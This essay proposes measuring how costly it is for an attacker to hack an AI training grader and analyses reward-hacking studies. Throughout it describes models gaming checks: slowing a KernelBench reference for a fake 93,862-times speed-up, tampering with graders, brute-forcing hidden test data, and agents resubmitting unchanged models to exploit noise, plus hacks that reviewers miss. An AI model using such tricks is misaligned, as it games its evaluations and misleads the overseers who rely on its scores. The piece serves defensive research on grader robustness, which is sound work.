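
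### Repairs against a moving attacker

Let W be the work that a fixed *reference attacker* needs for one working hack by the cheapest method. The developer keeps this attacker unchanged from year to year. Let E be the efficiency of the current attacker relative to the reference, so that an attacker with an E of 8 needs an eighth of the work. The work that the current attacker needs is then:

K = W / E

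Repairs raise W and better models raise E, so repair gains ground only if W grows by a larger factor than E.

Suppose that in January the reference attacker is also the best available and needs $100 to hack a grader. Over the year, the developer's repairs double the reference attacker's cost to $200, but new models become eight times as efficient as the reference attacker. By December the best available attacker needs only $25, so K has fallen to a quarter of its January value.

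| Invented example | January's grader | December's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reference attacker | $100 | $200 |
| December's best attacker | $12.50 | $25 |

Every repair worked, because December's best attacker would have needed only $12.50 without them. But K still fell, and to keep it at $100 the repairs would have had to raise W eightfold over the year, doubling it every four months.

A developer who ran only the frozen attacker would report that the grader had become twice as hard to hack. If the developer ran only the newest model each time, they would see the cost fall from $100 to $25 and might conclude that the repairs had been useless. To separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new models, the developer has to run both attackers against both versions of the grader.

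Zeng and colleagues' results allow this comparison with real models. In the next table, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the reference and the stronger Opus 5 is the current attacker. The average number of attempts per hack is one divided by the success rate.

| Test | Gemini, before repairs | Gemini, after | Opus 5, before | Opus 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, code hidden | 4.3 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
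| Terminal Bench, code visible | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| SETA, code hidden | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| KernelBench, code visible | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose a developer faced Gemini before the repairs and Opus 5 after them. On Terminal Bench with the code hidden, the number of attempts per hack would have risen from 4.3 to 8.3, so the benchmark would have become harder to hack. On KernelBench with the code visible, the repairs raised the number of attempts Gemini needed by 46 per cent, but Opus 5 then needed only 1.2, fewer than Gemini had needed before the repairs, so the benchmark would have become easier to hack despite them.

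Opus 5's advantage also depended on the grader. On Terminal Bench with the code hidden, it was about three times as efficient as Gemini before the repairs and about one and a half times as efficient afterwards. A developer therefore has to measure E again, running both attackers, for each version of the grader. The table only illustrates the method, because it averages over tasks instead of taking the cheapest hack, and an attempt may not cost the same for both models.

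The reference attacker will eventually become too weak to hack anything, or its supplier will withdraw it. Storing a copy of an open model protects the developer against withdrawal. To replace an attacker that is becoming too weak, the developer can run the old and new reference attackers side by side for one period and link the two series, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

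### When the search finds nothing

Zhong and colleagues' system labels a task "robust against the current hacker" after three failed attempts in a row. The label is suitably modest, since three failures prove little. After n independent failures, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n. If 100 attempts at $5 each all fail, p is at most about 3 per cent, and the expected cost of a hack is at least about $170. The developer should publish both that $500 of searching found nothing and that the cost is probably above $170. An unclaimed bounty also gives a lower bound, but this one is more useful because the developer knows that somebody looked and how hard.

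The bound holds only for that attacker. KernelBench rewards a program for running faster than a reference program, and on one of its tasks an attacker can cheat by slowing the reference down. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this trick produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers who could read the grader's code found it twice, but none of the 49 attempts without that access did.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a game of Wordle at six levels of difficulty, from an easily found file to an encrypted one in a dense maze of folders. It ran five models 30 times at each level, and the average rate of hacking fell as the difficulty rose. Two of the models hacked every time at the easiest level and never at the others. A developer could test a search for flaws in a similar way, by planting flaws of graded difficulty in a copy of the grader. If the search misses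 most of the moderately difficult ones, its failure to find flaws that weren't planted is weak evidence of safety.

### Who does the attacking

Automated search inside the company is cheap, and it is the only source of attacks that the developer can repeat exactly, but it finds only the attacks that the model can generate. Zhong and colleagues' repairs more than halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on Terminal Bench when the model had to find its own hacks. When they gave the model eight ideas that people had published, the repairs lowered the rate only from 50 to 39 per cent, because the automated search had not prepared for some of the attacks that people had thought of.

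Outsiders already supply such ideas without pay. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 ways to cheat on KernelBench from the project's public discussion pages, research blogs and papers by other teams. A bounty could attract more, and Google's contest for Linux kernel exploits is a workable model. The developer would freeze a version of the grader, announce a reward, and pay anyone whose submission gets full marks but fails the independent check. Because a program can do most of the checking, worthless reports should be less of a problem than they were for curl's bounty.

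A bounty on a grader has two drawbacks that a software maker's bounty does not. Outsiders would need to see the grader or probe it repeatedly, so the developer would lose the protection of keeping its code hidden. The hacks they submit could also end up in training data, and *Countdown-Code* showed that even a few examples can teach a model to exploit a grader. The developer would have to keep submissions secret until it repaired the grader and exclude them from training afterwards.

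Logs of ordinary training and testing are a third source. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, used AI to read all 2,912 attempts by fourteen models and checked each reported hack by hand. Of these attempts, 38 (1.3 per cent) included an effort to cheat. Only eight of the 38 earned any reward, and tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grading ran on its own clean copy of the code. One model tried to brute-force the hidden numbers that generated the test data, and failed.

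Logs are most useful for a cost measure if they include failed attempts. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has an AI judge score each attempt for suspicion from 0 to 1, where 0.3 marks questionable behaviour and 0.85 a deliberate strategy to pass the checks without doing the repair. A hack counts as successful only if the agent also received the reward. With these scores, the developer can divide the total effort by the number of successes.

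The 1.3 per cent in OWE-Bench cannot be converted into a cost, because most of those models were not trying to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) addresses this problem with a training prompt that states that one purpose of the run is to test the environment for flaws, and asks the model to hack whenever it can. Such a prompt may also strengthen the model's habit of hacking, so a developer would be wise to use it on a copy of the model and then discard the copy.

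In-house search is the best basis for K because comparing versions requires repeating the same attack. Outsiders or logs can then reveal a cheaper method that the search missed, in which case K for that version has to be lowered.

### What repairs cost

Zeng and colleagues spent an estimated $643 on model use to repair graders for 313 tasks, or between $1.45 and $4.42 per task depending on the collection. These figures exclude preparation and some of the judging and review calls, but they are still far less than the cost of the engineers' reviews in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

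The cheapest repairs were not the best value. The table shows how well different repair procedures worked on Terminal Bench against Opus 5 when it could read the grader's code. Before these repairs, with only the separate workspace in place, Opus 5 succeeded in 96.1 per cent of attempts.

| Procedure | Cost per task | Opus 5's success at cheating | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair after a batch of attacks, with checks on honest solutions | $0.24 | 83.3% | 93.8% |
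| Repeated attack and repair, attacker cannot read the code | $0.54 | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Repeated attack and repair, attacker can read the code | $1.45 | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| The same without checks on honest solutions | $2.08 | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The full procedure cost six times as much as a single repair and removed about two and a half times as many successful attacks. Dropping the checks on honest solutions produced the most secure grader, but it rejected more than a quarter of honest attempts and cost more.

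Sharing repairs across tasks spreads their cost. Zhong and colleagues let the agents that repaired different KernelBench tasks copy each other's patches. The final grader for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none written for that task. The group estimates spending about $5,000 on model use for all its repairs, comparisons and tests. It also ran an eight-GPU machine for about 48 hours.

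Patching the grader can't fix every flaw. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test's container an ordinary deletion leaves exactly the same traces. The developer has to redesign such a task or drop it.

Anthropic's evidence on repair costs concerns models' behaviour, not graders. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten faults in small models, including reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time and comparing scores. For all ten faults, the best methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already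 used an automated agent to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 for each fault, plus the cost of graphics processors. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours, or about $128 of model use. A researcher who used the full eight hours allowed would have cost $1,200.

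The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. But the researchers each submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and the study reports the best. The $4 an hour also excludes the cost of having people choose and validate the tests. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

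Cheaper repair raises K only if the developer buys more of it and W rises as a result. Chen and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because they expect harder faults to appear only during tasks that last for days. Experiments on those faults would be slow, while feedback on a model's abilities is easier to get, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. If graders follow the same pattern, W will grow more slowly than E, as in the invented example.

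### Does K share the faults of exploit prices?

A price is credible because somebody has paid it, and nobody openly buys hacks of graders. But the lack of a market is partly an advantage for measuring cost. K includes only what the attacker spends, unlike an exploit's price. The developer can also run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the old and new graders on the same day, which no one can do with a broker's price list, so changes in demand can't affect the result.

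Zhong and colleagues scored one stored set of attacks against every version of a grader. This is sound only because the attackers never saw the grader's code or their own scores. An attacker who had seen either would have changed its approach after a repair. Without a market, though, the developer loses an outsider with a financial reason to prove the figure wrong. A bounty would restore some of that incentive.

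A more serious difference is that the system exploiting a grader is often the model being trained. A criminal gives up when an exploit costs more than it would bring in, but cost doesn't deter a model in training, because the developer pays for every attempt. K therefore has to be compared with the amount of training rather than the value of a hack. The runs that Deng and colleagues studied averaged about 59,000 attempts. To keep the chance of one or more successful hacks below 5 per cent over that many attempts, the chance per attempt must be below about one in 1.15 million. One success matters because training then makes the same behaviour more likely.

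No search of a few hundred attempts can establish such a low rate. However, the search uses attackers who are told to cheat and allowed to read the grader's code. If they need thousands of attempts, a model that is merely trying to do its task should need many more. That margin shrinks during training, because the model gets better at whatever this grader rewards, so the developer should repeat the measurement with copies of the model saved during training.

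Unnoticed hacks make K too high, because W is the cost of the cheapest hack found. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of the agents' records wrongly cleared 33 of 505 confirmed hacks. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment behind several cybersecurity incidents. The developer can reduce the error by examining successful attempts as well as suspicious behaviour, as *TestJack* (2026) sets out to do for 4,487 attempts that had passed coding tests.

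The direction of this error is known, because a newly discovered hack can lower K for a given version but never raise it. Comparing two versions does not cancel the error. Repairs tend to remove the obvious hacks first, so a larger share of the remaining hacks may be ones that reviewers miss.

Sometimes nobody can check whether the true goal was met. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor other systems detect. Without an independent check on the grader for such work, nobody can tell which high scores are hacks, so K is undefined. A developer can check a small sample by much slower or more expensive means, such as waiting for the eventual outcome or hiring a panel of experts, and measure K there. It should report K as "not measured" for everything else. This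 limits the measure's scope but does not overcome the objection, which is serious because the goals that are hardest to check may be the ones that matter most.

Finally, K is itself a proxy, and a developer could game it by choosing a weak reference attacker, stopping the search early, repairing only what that attacker finds, or letting the grader reject almost everything. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. A developer could do the same by repeating the K measurement until it came out well.

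The defences are to set the attack plan in advance, publish every run, and report K alongside the rate at which honest solutions pass. The attacker must also be new to the repairs. Zeng and colleagues used models that had no record of the earlier attacks. Wang and colleagues found that their patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when their system searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the tests.

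A developer that uses K only internally gains little from overstating it, because it will train its next model with the same graders. But a developer that publishes K to reassure customers or regulators has a reason to overstate it, so it should let someone else choose the attacker and run the attacks.
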